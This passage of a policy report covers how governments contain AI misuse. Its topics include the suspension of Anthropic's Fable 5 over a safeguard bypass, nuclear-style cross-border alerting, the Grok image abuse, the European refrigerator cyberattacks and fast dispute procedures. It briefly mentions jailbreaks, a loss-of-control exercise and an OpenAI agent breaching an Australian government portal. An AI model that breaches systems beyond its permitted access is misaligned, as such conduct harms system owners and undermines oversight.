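The Fable 5 order also shows the harm a mistaken shutdown could do. The government's letter did not detail its concern, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the method to find a few minor software flaws that were already public. It says other available models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If so, the shutdown took a security tool away from defenders but did little to hold back attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic also suspects that no current model can resist every jailbreak. If that is right, a rule that one jailbreak justifies a recall would take every frontier model off the market.

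This account comes from a company that was losing money every day. Gerke's *Sperre von Fable 5* reports that US officials cited espionage as well as security flaws. The officials may have had intelligence they could not share. The public cannot tell whether the order was justified. That is a problem even if it was, because no one can learn from this case when the next order would be justified.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) reports that the company also added a classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws and restored access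 gradually. After a shutdown that began over a disputed jailbreak, Anthropic had thus accepted a duty to report misuse that no statute imposes on its competitors.

A simple calculation helps with the decision to shut something down. Let *p* be the chance that the suspected misuse is real, *H* the harm it would do per hour, *s* the share of that harm a measure would stop and *C* the measure's cost per hour to innocent users. The measure is worth taking when

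p × s × H > C

The table gives the lowest *p* that justifies each measure, with invented figures.

| Measure | Cost per hour | Share of harm stopped | If harm is $1 million an hour | If harm is $100 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend suspected accounts | $200 | 60% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Switch off one feature | $50,000 | 80% | 6% | 0.06% |
| Withdraw the model | $2 million | 95% | Never | 2% |

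A developer can suspend accounts on very weak evidence if it restores them quickly. Withdrawing a model makes sense only when the possible harm is enormous, and even then, less disruptive measures should come first. Once the developer has suspended the accounts, withdrawal stops only another 35% of the harm, so the chance needed to justify it (last column) rises from about 2% to nearly 6%.

Longer shutdowns also cost more. At $2 million an hour, a shutdown as long as Fable 5's would cost nearly $900 million, so an emergency order should expire after a few days unless officials present evidence for renewing it. The dispute procedures cover how a company can challenge the order in the meantime.

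The calculation leaves out some harms that are hard to value in money. Hospitals, schools and small firms may have no substitute ready when a model becomes unavailable. A false alarm also makes staff and ministers slower to act the next time. But requiring near certainty before acting would be worse when an attack could kill people, since the evidence may become conclusive only after the attack has succeeded.

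### China's emergency planning

China includes AI incidents in its general system for handling emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. The guidelines cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommend automatically monitoring a model's inputs and outputs.

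In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (earlier titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*), Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose measures to fill out this plan. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make each frontier developer maintain a safety policy, a form of advance commitment that leading AI companies elsewhere already use. The developer would announce how it tests for dangerous capabilities, which results would trigger a stronger response and what it would then do. It would repeat the tests at set intervals so that they also served as a warning system.

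These measures belong to the first two of China's four phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The proposal would help a developer decide in advance when a model is too dangerous to release, but it offers much less to an official who learns that somebody is using the model to attack a power grid. It also focuses on catastrophic risks such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so it does not cover ordinary fraud.

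China's binding rules are more useful for everyday containment. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must act against that user, for example by issuing a warning, limiting functions or suspending the service. It must also keep records and tell the authorities. This combines three of the steps described above in one legal duty that covers misuse of any size. But the same rules require models to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese law makes some political speech illegal. A democracy could copy the procedure but would need a much narrower list of offences.

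### What crisis exercises have shown

Much of the evidence about governments' readiness for a severe AI incident comes from simulations, because few governments have had to contain one. On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, ran a simulation in Washington. Participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. They had to decide how much to trust the information and what response would be proportionate.

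One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concludes that current crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. The workshop is weak evidence of how governments would perform, because it was a single session at a conference, the organisers chose the scenario and wrote the account, and they published no measure of how well the teams did. The scenario was also mainly a control incident, and the US agencies have since written a manual for those. Still, the players' uncertainty over whether they faced an accident or a foreign attack is realistic, and would be at least as great in a misuse incident.

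CISA held two exercises in 2024, the first with more than 50 experts and the second with about 150. The exercises led to a playbook in January 2025 that explains what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about an AI-related cyber incident and how the agency will share that information. The playbook is more useful than a general warning, but agreeing on a procedure doesn't show that people can follow it in the middle of the night. An unannounced drill that timed each step, from the first alert to the suspension of an account, would be better evidence of that than these exercises.

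### A British plan for false information in emergencies

False information needs to be contained quickly because people act on it within hours. After three girls were murdered in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims about the attacker's identity helped set off riots across the country. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) have identified at least 15 major crises since that month in which AI-driven information threats played a role, including Southport and the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025. The threats included deepfakes, networks of automated accounts that imitate people, and false material planted where AI models would learn from it.

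*UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes proposals the centre published in February 2026. Under these proposals, the government would track indicators during a crisis and step up its response when they crossed a severity threshold. Formal data-sharing arrangements between the government and AI companies would let both intervene quickly. Companies would display prominent warnings when users asked chatbots about unfolding events, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would open new channels for sharing threat intelligence.

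The researchers based this on existing studies, interviews with 25 experts and a simulated security incident. This evidence is reasonable support for the claim that officials lack a procedure, but weaker support for claims about how much damage AI does, because a crisis can count towards the 15 even if AI played a small part in it. Southport is an example, because people could have spread a false name without AI.

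Thresholds for intervening would help officials avoid both panic and delay. For example, a fake video with 2,000 views might only need monitoring, while one with two million that gives a supposed attacker's address would justify contacting the platforms and the police immediately. But ministers could use the same procedure against embarrassing but accurate reports, especially as the first official account of a crisis is often wrong. The government could reduce that risk by publishing the thresholds in advance, basing them on the likelihood of violence, and disclosing every request it made to a company once the crisis is over.

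### When the developer has no switch

Most of these steps work only if a developer can turn something off. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but the old copies keep working, so responders have to look for someone else who can interrupt the attack.

A service that runs open-weight models for customers has nearly the same options as a developer. It can suspend accounts, save logs and pass on warnings. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require such services, along with developers, deployers and users, to secure the systems they control. The idea is sound because these services are often the last point where anyone can stop the model itself, though OpenAI would benefit from rules that raised its competitors' costs. Platforms that only store model files for download can do less. They can take a file down, which stops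 new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies.

Attackers can avoid both by running the model on their own computers or by using a service in a country that ignores complaints. Containment then depends on what the likely targets do. Banks can delay suspicious transfers, and network operators can fix the weakness that an attack exploits and disconnect infected machines. Warnings matter far more here, since the first victim's records may be the only evidence other targets have. Those records would quickly go out of date if somebody released a computer worm like the one University of Toronto researchers demonstrated, because its behaviour changes.

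The police are the only responders who can stop the person behind an incident. They can seize servers and make arrests, though usually not within hours and often not across borders. Courts can sometimes help them act faster. In 2021, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software, a US court allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers without first asking the owners. This stopped the hackers from using that code to get back in, but the owners still had to fix the flaws and search for anything else the hackers had left behind.

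## Alerting and coordinating with other countries

An attacker who loses access in one country can continue in another unless someone has warned the people there. Since 1986, a treaty has obliged states to warn each other of nuclear accidents that may spread radiation across borders. No such treaty covers AI misuse, so governments have improvised or relied on networks built for ordinary cyberattacks.

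### The Chernobyl delay and the two conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries. Two days later an employee set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant over 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes looked for a leak of their own before working out from the wind that the contamination came from the Soviet Union. Soviet television broadcast a short statement that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. Neighbouring governments had lost time they could have used to keep dairy cattle indoors and hand out iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid best when taken before or soon after exposure.

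Five months later, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, adopted two conventions. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must give notice if three things are true:

- the accident involves a nuclear facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape
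- the release has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for another country's radiological safety

The state must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith". It first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then sends further details as it learns them. The table lists the convention's requirements alongside hypothetical counterparts for AI misuse.

| Nuclear accident | AI misuse |
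|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the misuse began and where the victims are |
| Facility involved | Model or service, if known |
| Cause, and how the release may develop | Type of misuse, and whether it is continuing |
| Amount and character of the release | Number of accounts, victims and systems involved |
| Weather and monitoring data | Other services open to the same misuse |
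| Protective measures taken or planned | Accounts closed, repairs available, advice to the public |

The convention covers releases that are merely likely, so a government cannot wait until people fall ill before reporting. The EU's reporting duty for AI companies, by contrast, starts only after serious harm. The convention is weak in other ways. Each government judges for itself whether an accident could matter to other countries, and it faces no penalty for staying silent. Governments can also choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

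The second treaty, the Assistance Convention, lets a state ask the IAEA or any other party for help. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, but it can refuse. In 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, which contaminated part of the city and killed four people. Specialists from several countries went there to help.

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre serves both conventions. Each party names a contact point that the centre can reach at any hour. When a report arrives through a protected website, the centre's staff check that it is genuine, pass it to the countries at risk and to bodies such as the World Health Organization, and arrange help if the reporting country asks for it. If they first hear of an accident from another source, they ask the country concerned about it. The centre handles emergencies whatever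 their cause, including deliberate acts.

There is no comparable system for passing alerts about AI incidents between countries. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal, the company sent its notice to a general public inbox. A list of contact points staffed around the clock would cost little, and governments could draw one up without agreeing on anything else about AI.

### The nuclear event scale

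The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 so that officials could tell the public how serious an event was. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
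| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Theft of a weak radioactive source |

National authorities assign the level based on the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the facility, and how many layers of protection failed. An event can therefore be rated even if nothing escapes. A fire at Vandellòs released no radioactivity, but it disabled several safety systems and was rated level 3.

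Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan's regulator rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake and tsunami struck the plant. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. Each step on the scale is tenfold, so the rating nominally rose a thousandfold in a month. Most of the radioactivity had escaped in March, but officials needed weeks to estimate how much. The final rating then led people to overestimate the accident, because it gave Fukushima the same rating as Chernobyl when the estimated release was roughly a tenth as large.

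### Scoring AI incidents

The OECD's 2024 definitions (Perset and Aranda) already contain a rough severity scale. A "serious" AI incident ranks above an ordinary one and involves, for example, a death or the irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An "AI disaster" ranks higher still and disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope using only its own resources. The MIT tracker also scores individual cases by severity, though even human experts often disagree about how severe a case is. The US agencies have left such scores for future work.

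Nuclear officials have an advantage here because they can measure radioactivity in a common unit. AI misuse takes people's money, privacy, safety and trust, and no unit covers all of these. Even for money alone, the score depends on what counts as one event. Suppose a scale puts a loss of $1 million at level 3 and adds a level for each tenfold increase:

level = 3 + log₁₀(loss ÷ $1 million), rounded down

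If an official scores a dating-app ring that takes $28 million as one incident, the result is 3 + 1.4, which is level 4. If another official scores each of the ring's 20,000 victims separately, the average loss of $1,400 gives 3 − 2.9, which is level 0. The first official might alert other countries that night, while the second would file 20,000 level 0 reports.

Intent is a further obstacle. The manual for the nuclear scale excludes malicious acts because the scale measures safety, not security. The culprit in a misuse incident may attack again, and a measure of past damage does not capture that risk. An AI scale could score failed protections, as the nuclear scale does, which would give near misses some weight. It would also have to cover whether the culprit is still active and whether other models are open to the same misuse.

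A government deciding whether to alert its ministers immediately would learn more from a provisional rating of the incident as local, national or international, with short statements of the harm so far, whether it is continuing, and which safeguards have failed, than from a single severity score. A score might still be useful later for comparing cases, once investigators have established the facts.

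### A database of thefts and smuggling

For misuse, the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database may be a better model than the accident treaty or the scale. The agency set it up in 1995, after police in Europe caught several people smuggling nuclear material out of the former Soviet bloc. About 145 states voluntarily report thefts, illegal sales and other cases in which nuclear or radioactive material is outside official control, including failed attempts.

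The agency sorts the reports into three groups by intent: confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use, cases that probably had no such purpose, and cases where the intent is unknown. Between 1993 and the end of 2024, states reported 4,390 incidents, of which 353 (8%) were in the first group. Many of the others involved carelessness, such as sending a radioactive device to a scrapyard. Public AI incident databases could adopt the "unknown" group, since their editors often cannot tell whether a harm was deliberate.

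Participating states see the details of each case, while the public sees only totals and trends. This confidentiality makes it easier for states to report a theft that embarrasses a government or that police are still investigating. It also means outsiders cannot check the entries, and a state can leave out whatever it likes.

A similar database for AI would depend on developers for much of the evidence. It would also receive far more reports. The nuclear database received 147 in 2024, while a single AI company may close more accounts than that in a day. States would therefore need to limit reports to misuse that crosses borders and exceeds some threshold of harm, and leave ordinary fraud to the police.

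### Grok and the country-by-country response

In December 2025 users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would digitally undress people in uploaded photographs. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that it was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualised images an hour, some of children. This was misuse, because users asked for the images, but xAI's safeguards should have blocked the requests.

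Governments reacted within days, each in its own way:

| Where | Response |
|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Banned Grok |
| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation by Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that hosts Grok |
| India | Demanded compliance reports |
| Brazil | The chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action |
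| European Union | The Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents |
| California | The attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter |

xAI then blocked such images in places where they were illegal, so what Grok would do to a photograph depended on where the user was. A woman in a country with strict laws could still find herself in an image that somebody had made elsewhere.

Just Security attributes the fragmented response to a lack of infrastructure rather than a lack of political will. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already had a network of contact points that operates around the clock, but only for states that have joined the convention. The network handles only police cooperation, so a regulator cannot use it to get a feature switched off.

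The article's diagnosis is only partly convincing. Chernobyl's neighbours did not know about the accident, but faster notification would have changed little with Grok, because users were posting the images on a public network and everybody already knew. Regulators could have gained more by agreeing on one demand, such as switching the feature off everywhere until xAI had fixed it, and by sharing the evidence each was collecting separately. Because their countries' laws differ, a joint demand would have had to rest on what all of them prohibit, and sexual images of children would have been the obvious place to start.

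### The attacks on refrigerators and blood banks

The autumn 2026 attacks on European refrigeration systems tested cross-border alerts much more directly. On the night of 11 October, intruders changed the temperature settings in around 700 French grocery stores, spoiling food and causing at least 15 fires, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). A second wave on 1–2 November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries. *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that it also reached three plasma storage sites of the French national blood service, where alarms and staff prevented any losses.

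On the available evidence, these were ordinary cyberattacks, though their scale and suddenness may suggest AI misuse. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, reported on 6 November that no clear evidence had linked them to AI or automation. The article is easy to misread on this point because it mentions them next to campaigns that did use AI. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026), a security company's analysis, calls the attacks "trivial" and blames badly secured equipment that almost anyone who found it could have tampered with. The attacks are still relevant because the response to an AI-assisted attack on the same equipment would have gone through the same channels.

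Those channels worked quickly once the second wave hit. Xinhua's *EU says supermarket cyberattacks not isolated, investigations ongoing* (2026) reports that the European Commission held two coordination meetings on 3 November. One brought together EU bodies, including the police agency Europol. The other used EU-CyCLONe, the network of national authorities that manage large cyber crises. The next day the Commission, Europol's cybercrime centre, the EU's cybersecurity agency and two networks of national authorities issued a joint warning. Sweden's government response team, CERT-SE, republished it for Swedish organisations on 6 November in *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026), with advice to check their equipment and install updates.

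The warning also reached the United States. *FBI issues warning as hackers target grocery store refrigerators* (Marsden, 2026) describes an alert of 5 November in which the FBI and other US agencies mentioned attacks on "three foreign blood service facilities". The agencies did not name the country or a culprit, and American cold-storage companies did not need those details to protect themselves. An organisation through which healthcare companies share intelligence also told its members to secure their systems (McLaughlin, 2026, *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack*).

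The joint European warning nevertheless came 24 days after the first wave. The agencies may have exchanged technical details privately in the meantime, but many shops and a blood service were still exposed on 1 November. Sabin reports that over the summer the Pentagon had already been investigating suspected hacks of refrigeration systems on its bases. If those hacks involved similar equipment, a public warning in August might have protected the French shops.

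### Who did it, and who needs to know

Working out who was responsible took longer than warning people, and accounts of who was behind the attacks conflict. On 9 November France accused Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, of the October attacks. According to Martin, the five-page French report cites traces of Farsi text, as well as tools and infrastructure that investigators connected to the unit. France summoned the Iranian ambassador, and prosecutors requested international arrest warrants. Satter and Stargardter (2026), in *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*, note that Iran routinely denies carrying out such operations and that Reuters could not establish exactly how the French reached their conclusion.

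The French report does not address the November wave. In a video on 4 November, two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks. Shakirov (2026), in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, doubts their claim because they offered no evidence and made it only after someone else had suggested they were involved. Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state, according to DomainTools Investigations. These views are compatible if different people carried out the two waves, which would not be surprising given how easy the equipment was to tamper with.

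The Commission was right to hold its coordination meetings while refusing to name a suspect. If European governments had waited to agree on a culprit before warning anyone, the warnings might still not have gone out. Governments should also warn each other about AI misuse before they know who is responsible, because investigators have to establish both who attacked and which model they used. A hospital needs to know which product attackers are targeting and how to protect it. The developer and diplomats care a great deal whether the attackers used a Chinese open-weight model or an American chatbot, but they can find out later.

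Some attacks use AI, which leaves governments less time to warn each other. Sabin reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used an AI-powered tool to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days in October 2026. At that rate, about 18 organisations a day, a warning that took 48 hours to reach other governments would arrive after roughly 36 more organisations had been targeted.

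### A network of AI safety institutes

A Just Security article proposes a standing rapid-response network of national AI safety institutes. Members would commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever a harm crosses a border. Large economies would also sign notification agreements, which the article compares to nuclear hotlines. A country that received a notice would have to respond as far as its own laws allow, and the agreements would set a minimum response that every signatory could manage.

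The proposal uses existing institutions whose staff understand the models. But the institutes mostly do research. They have no power over companies, and few are set up to respond to emergencies outside working hours. In December 2025, the members of their international network renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which suggests that it has moved further from this role. Computer emergency response teams already share warnings every day, so adding AI specialists to them would probably be quicker than turning researchers into emergency responders. The institutes could then advise on questions only they can answer, such as whether other models have the same weakness.

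According to the article, the agreements are also likely to take effect within months because they need no new treaty body. A legal duty to respond would be harder to agree on than this suggests, because many parliaments would have to approve it. Yet the Early Notification Convention entered into force in October 1986, six months after the Chernobyl accident, with only three states bound by it at first. A small group of countries could start the same way.

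Membership is the most contentious part. Just Security proposes including China in the network from the beginning. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, considers it more feasible to start with allied countries, because they already trust each other with intelligence. It suggests the same institutes as hosts, but for teams of experts who would diagnose a threat and help contain it. An allied network could begin sooner and share more, but it would leave out China, which develops most of the best open-weight models. The developers of those models could identify the affected versions and release safer ones. A reasonable compromise would be to share detailed evidence with allies and a basic warning with everyone.

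### Treaties in a drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that states will agree on much before a crisis. They argue that the United States has little reason to bind its own industry and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. A severe incident could briefly make states more willing to agree, as Chernobyl did, but governments would then have no time to negotiate from scratch. They therefore recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance.

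Chatham House says states should settle such a draft's scope, main duties and wording in advance, build it in modules they can adapt to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. They can leave the hardest arguments, such as who pays, until they have to bring the draft into force. Its example is a US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. That draft was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

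Chernobyl supports this argument better than the paper's summary suggests. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985. Few governments paid them much attention, but negotiators could build on both texts after the accident. This helps explain how they finished two treaties in five months.

The paper proposes adding agreed "red lines", such as using AI to design a biological weapon. Crossing one would trigger a set procedure. It also recommends confidential channels between officials, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and joint attribution, in which several countries investigate together and publish one finding. Joint attribution might have spared Europe the conflicting accounts of the refrigerator attacks, but agreeing on a text could have delayed France's announcement by weeks. A government that secretly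 crosses a red line will not report itself, and its rivals may disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

A draft written in advance may also not fit the crisis that comes. One about AI-designed pathogens would be little help against a wave of automated bank fraud. The modular design reduces this problem. Drafters should probably begin with a basic duty to notify, since it would be useful in almost any crisis.

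### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

A network of institutes would leave out most of the world. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil all acted against Grok, but none was among the network's ten founding members. The United Nations could include them. Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty, and that the UN's scientific panel on AI could afterwards review what went wrong.

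The UN is poorly suited to managing an emergency as it happens. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that it generally cannot override governments on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up. The IAEA, which is linked to the UN, shows that an international body can be useful without the power to override governments, because its emergency centre mainly checks messages and passes them on. A UN office with a small staff could do the same for AI, provided that countries sent it reports.

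On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham's government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", a political agreement that would cover human oversight of AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 has the right members, since both the United States and China belong to it, but its declarations are not binding and it has no permanent staff to receive warnings. The compact would be more useful in emergencies if it committed every member country to set up a contact point and to warn others by a deadline. A general promise of transparency would let governments decide case by case whether an incident was worth reporting.

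### Would rivals ever warn each other?

Sceptics have good reason to think states will stay silent when it matters. An intelligence agency that uses AI to break into foreign networks will not announce it. A government may also want to protect a national champion from embarrassment, or to keep watching an attacker who does not know they have been detected. Radioactivity crossing borders exposed the Chernobyl accident within days, but misuse of an AI model releases nothing comparable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that critics of the analogy also stress how hard AI is to detect, how much of its development involves private actors, and how much people disagree about its risks.

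Nuclear cooperation has a mixed record. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the US lead. Forty years later, still during the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union accepted a treaty duty to report nuclear accidents. This was a much smaller commitment, since they only had to share information about a danger to other countries, not allow inspections or hand over reactor designs. Hatz describes research by Ding (2024) on US cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety, which found that sharing more complex technology requires more trust because each side risks exposing its secrets. A warning that a fraud ring is using a certain app to target banks would expose very few secrets.

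The duty has not always worked. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and suspected Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. The levels over most of Europe were harmless, but had the release been more dangerous, neighbouring countries would still have depended on their own detectors.

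With AI misuse, however, the state that has to give the warning is usually not the one behind the attack. The nuclear convention places the duty on the country with jurisdiction over the facility, and the obvious counterpart for AI is the country where the developer is based. Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but the evidence was in the company's own logs in the United States. The US government could therefore have warned the other countries whose organisations were targeted without China's cooperation. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the first victim's government would have had to give the warning instead.

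Criminal misuse should be even easier to coordinate on, because rival states all want to stop it. Chinese citizens also lose money to romance scams, and no government gains when a criminal tries to make a pathogen. An agreement could begin with these cases and with control incidents, where apologizing usually harms a state less than being found out. States would continue to handle each other's espionage through accusations, sanctions and military hotlines.

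Secrecy would remain a problem even between friendly countries, especially when a warning might reveal how an agency knows about an attack. One solution may be to follow the FBI's refrigerator alert, which described the threat and the remedy but not the victims or the source. An agreement could require governments to share the threat and the remedy immediately and let them withhold the rest for a fixed period, after which they would have to share it or explain to the other parties why they could not.

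## Existing procedures for settling urgent disputes

People who have received a warning may still disagree about who must stop the harm, hand over evidence or pay. Ordinary lawsuits are usually too slow to settle these disputes while a decision is still useful, so several fields have developed faster procedures. Examples include rulings within 24 hours at the Olympic Games and yearly meetings between rival navies.

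### From negotiation to injunction

The main ways of settling a dispute differ in who decides and what binds the parties.

| Method | Who decides | What binds |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | Only what they agree |
| Mediation | The parties, with a neutral person's help | Only what they agree |
| Provisional adjudication | A neutral adjudicator | The decision, until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement replaces it |
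| Arbitration | One or more arbitrators | A final award, which courts can enforce and rarely reconsider |
| Court injunction | A judge | An order to do or stop something, with penalties for disobedience |

Suppose a builder claims £400,000 for finished work and the client thinks it is worth £250,000. They might negotiate a price of £320,000 or fail to agree. A mediator can carry offers between them and point out weaknesses in each side's case, but either side can walk out. An adjudicator can order the client to pay £350,000 now, even if the client plans to sue later to get some of it back. An arbitrator's award of the same sum would normally be final. If the client were about to demolish the work before anyone could inspect it, a court could grant an injunction to stop them.

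Courts can grant a temporary injunction within days, or within hours in an emergency. Unlike an arbitrator, a court can bind people who have not agreed to take part. A US judge considers whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair without the injunction, how the injunction would affect the other side and whether it would serve the public interest. A developer seeking to suspend a government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would probably have to ask for an injunction.

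### British construction adjudication

A subcontractor may go bankrupt while waiting two years for a judgment. In the 1970s, standard British subcontracts began to provide for an adjudicator who decided what the main contractor had to pay until an arbitrator settled the matter, according to i-law's *Adjudication in Construction Law*. Parliament later made this a legal right through the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, Section 108*, which lets either party to a construction contract refer a dispute to adjudication without the other's consent.

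If a contract has no suitable procedure, *The Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* supply one:

1. The party with the complaint sends the other a notice that describes the dispute and the remedy it wants.
2. It asks the person named in the contract to act as adjudicator, or asks a nominating body to choose someone within five days.
3. Within seven days of the notice, it sends the adjudicator its case and supporting documents, with copies to the other side.
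4. The adjudicator can request documents, question the parties, visit the site and appoint experts. If a party ignores a request, the adjudicator can carry on without it and draw conclusions from its silence.
5. The adjudicator decides within 28 days of the referral, or 42 if the party that brought the case agrees. A longer extension needs both sides' consent.

The loser must normally comply immediately. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute.

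*2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) counted a record 2,264 referrals through ten nominating bodies in the year to April 2024. It also surveyed 166 people involved in adjudication. Of those who gave a typical duration, 16% said 28 days or less, 48% said 29 to 42 days and 32% said 43 to 75 days. The median answer for the adjudicator's total fee was £12,000 to £14,000.

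By comparison, most cases that go to a full trial in the specialist construction court take up to 12 to 18 months, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Annual Report of the Technology and Construction Court 2024* (2026). This comparison probably overstates adjudication's speed advantage, because the cases that reach trial tend to be harder.

Adjudicators' decisions usually end the dispute. In the survey, 52% of respondents said that none of their adjudicated disputes had gone on to a court or arbitrator in the past year, and another 18% put the share below 5%. Some losing parties may have dropped the dispute because pursuing it further would cost too much, so these answers are better evidence that the decisions last than that they are fair.

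### Emergency arbitrators

Companies from different countries often agree to arbitrate because neither trusts the other's courts. But setting up a tribunal can take months, and in the meantime one side could sell a disputed asset or destroy evidence. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation based in Paris, offers an emergency arbitrator for this period. The current procedure, in ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), took effect on 1 June.

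The companies consent to the emergency procedure through the arbitration clause in their contract, unless they opt out. A party to the clause can apply against another party, its successor or anyone else the president of ICC's arbitration court thinks may be bound by it. The procedure excludes disputes based on investment treaties. The applicant pays $50,000 and must normally start the main case within ten days.

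The ICC aims to appoint the arbitrator within two days, and the arbitrator then has 15 days after receiving the file to make an order. The arbitrator decides what evidence to take and can hold hearings by video, as long as each side has a reasonable chance to present its case. If advance notice would let the other side defeat the application, for example by moving money, the arbitrator can issue a preliminary order without notice but must then hear from that side immediately. Before the 2026 rules, some arbitrators had assumed they could make orders while an application was pending, but A&O Shearman's *ICC 2026 rules emergency arbitrations ex parte upgrade* explains that the lack of an express rule had caused uncertainty.

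The parties promise to obey the emergency arbitrator's order. The full tribunal can later change or cancel the order, is not bound by the emergency arbitrator's findings, and can rule on claims that a party disobeyed. The emergency arbitrator cannot sit on that tribunal.

The ICC has handled 287 emergency applications since 2012, or about 20 a year (ICC, 2026). That figure does not show how many led to an order or how many companies obeyed.

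### Olympic panels

An athlete excluded from a race needs a ruling before it starts. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), based in Switzerland, has therefore set up a temporary division at every Olympic Games since 1996, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. The division hears disputes that arise during the Games or in the ten days before the opening ceremony.

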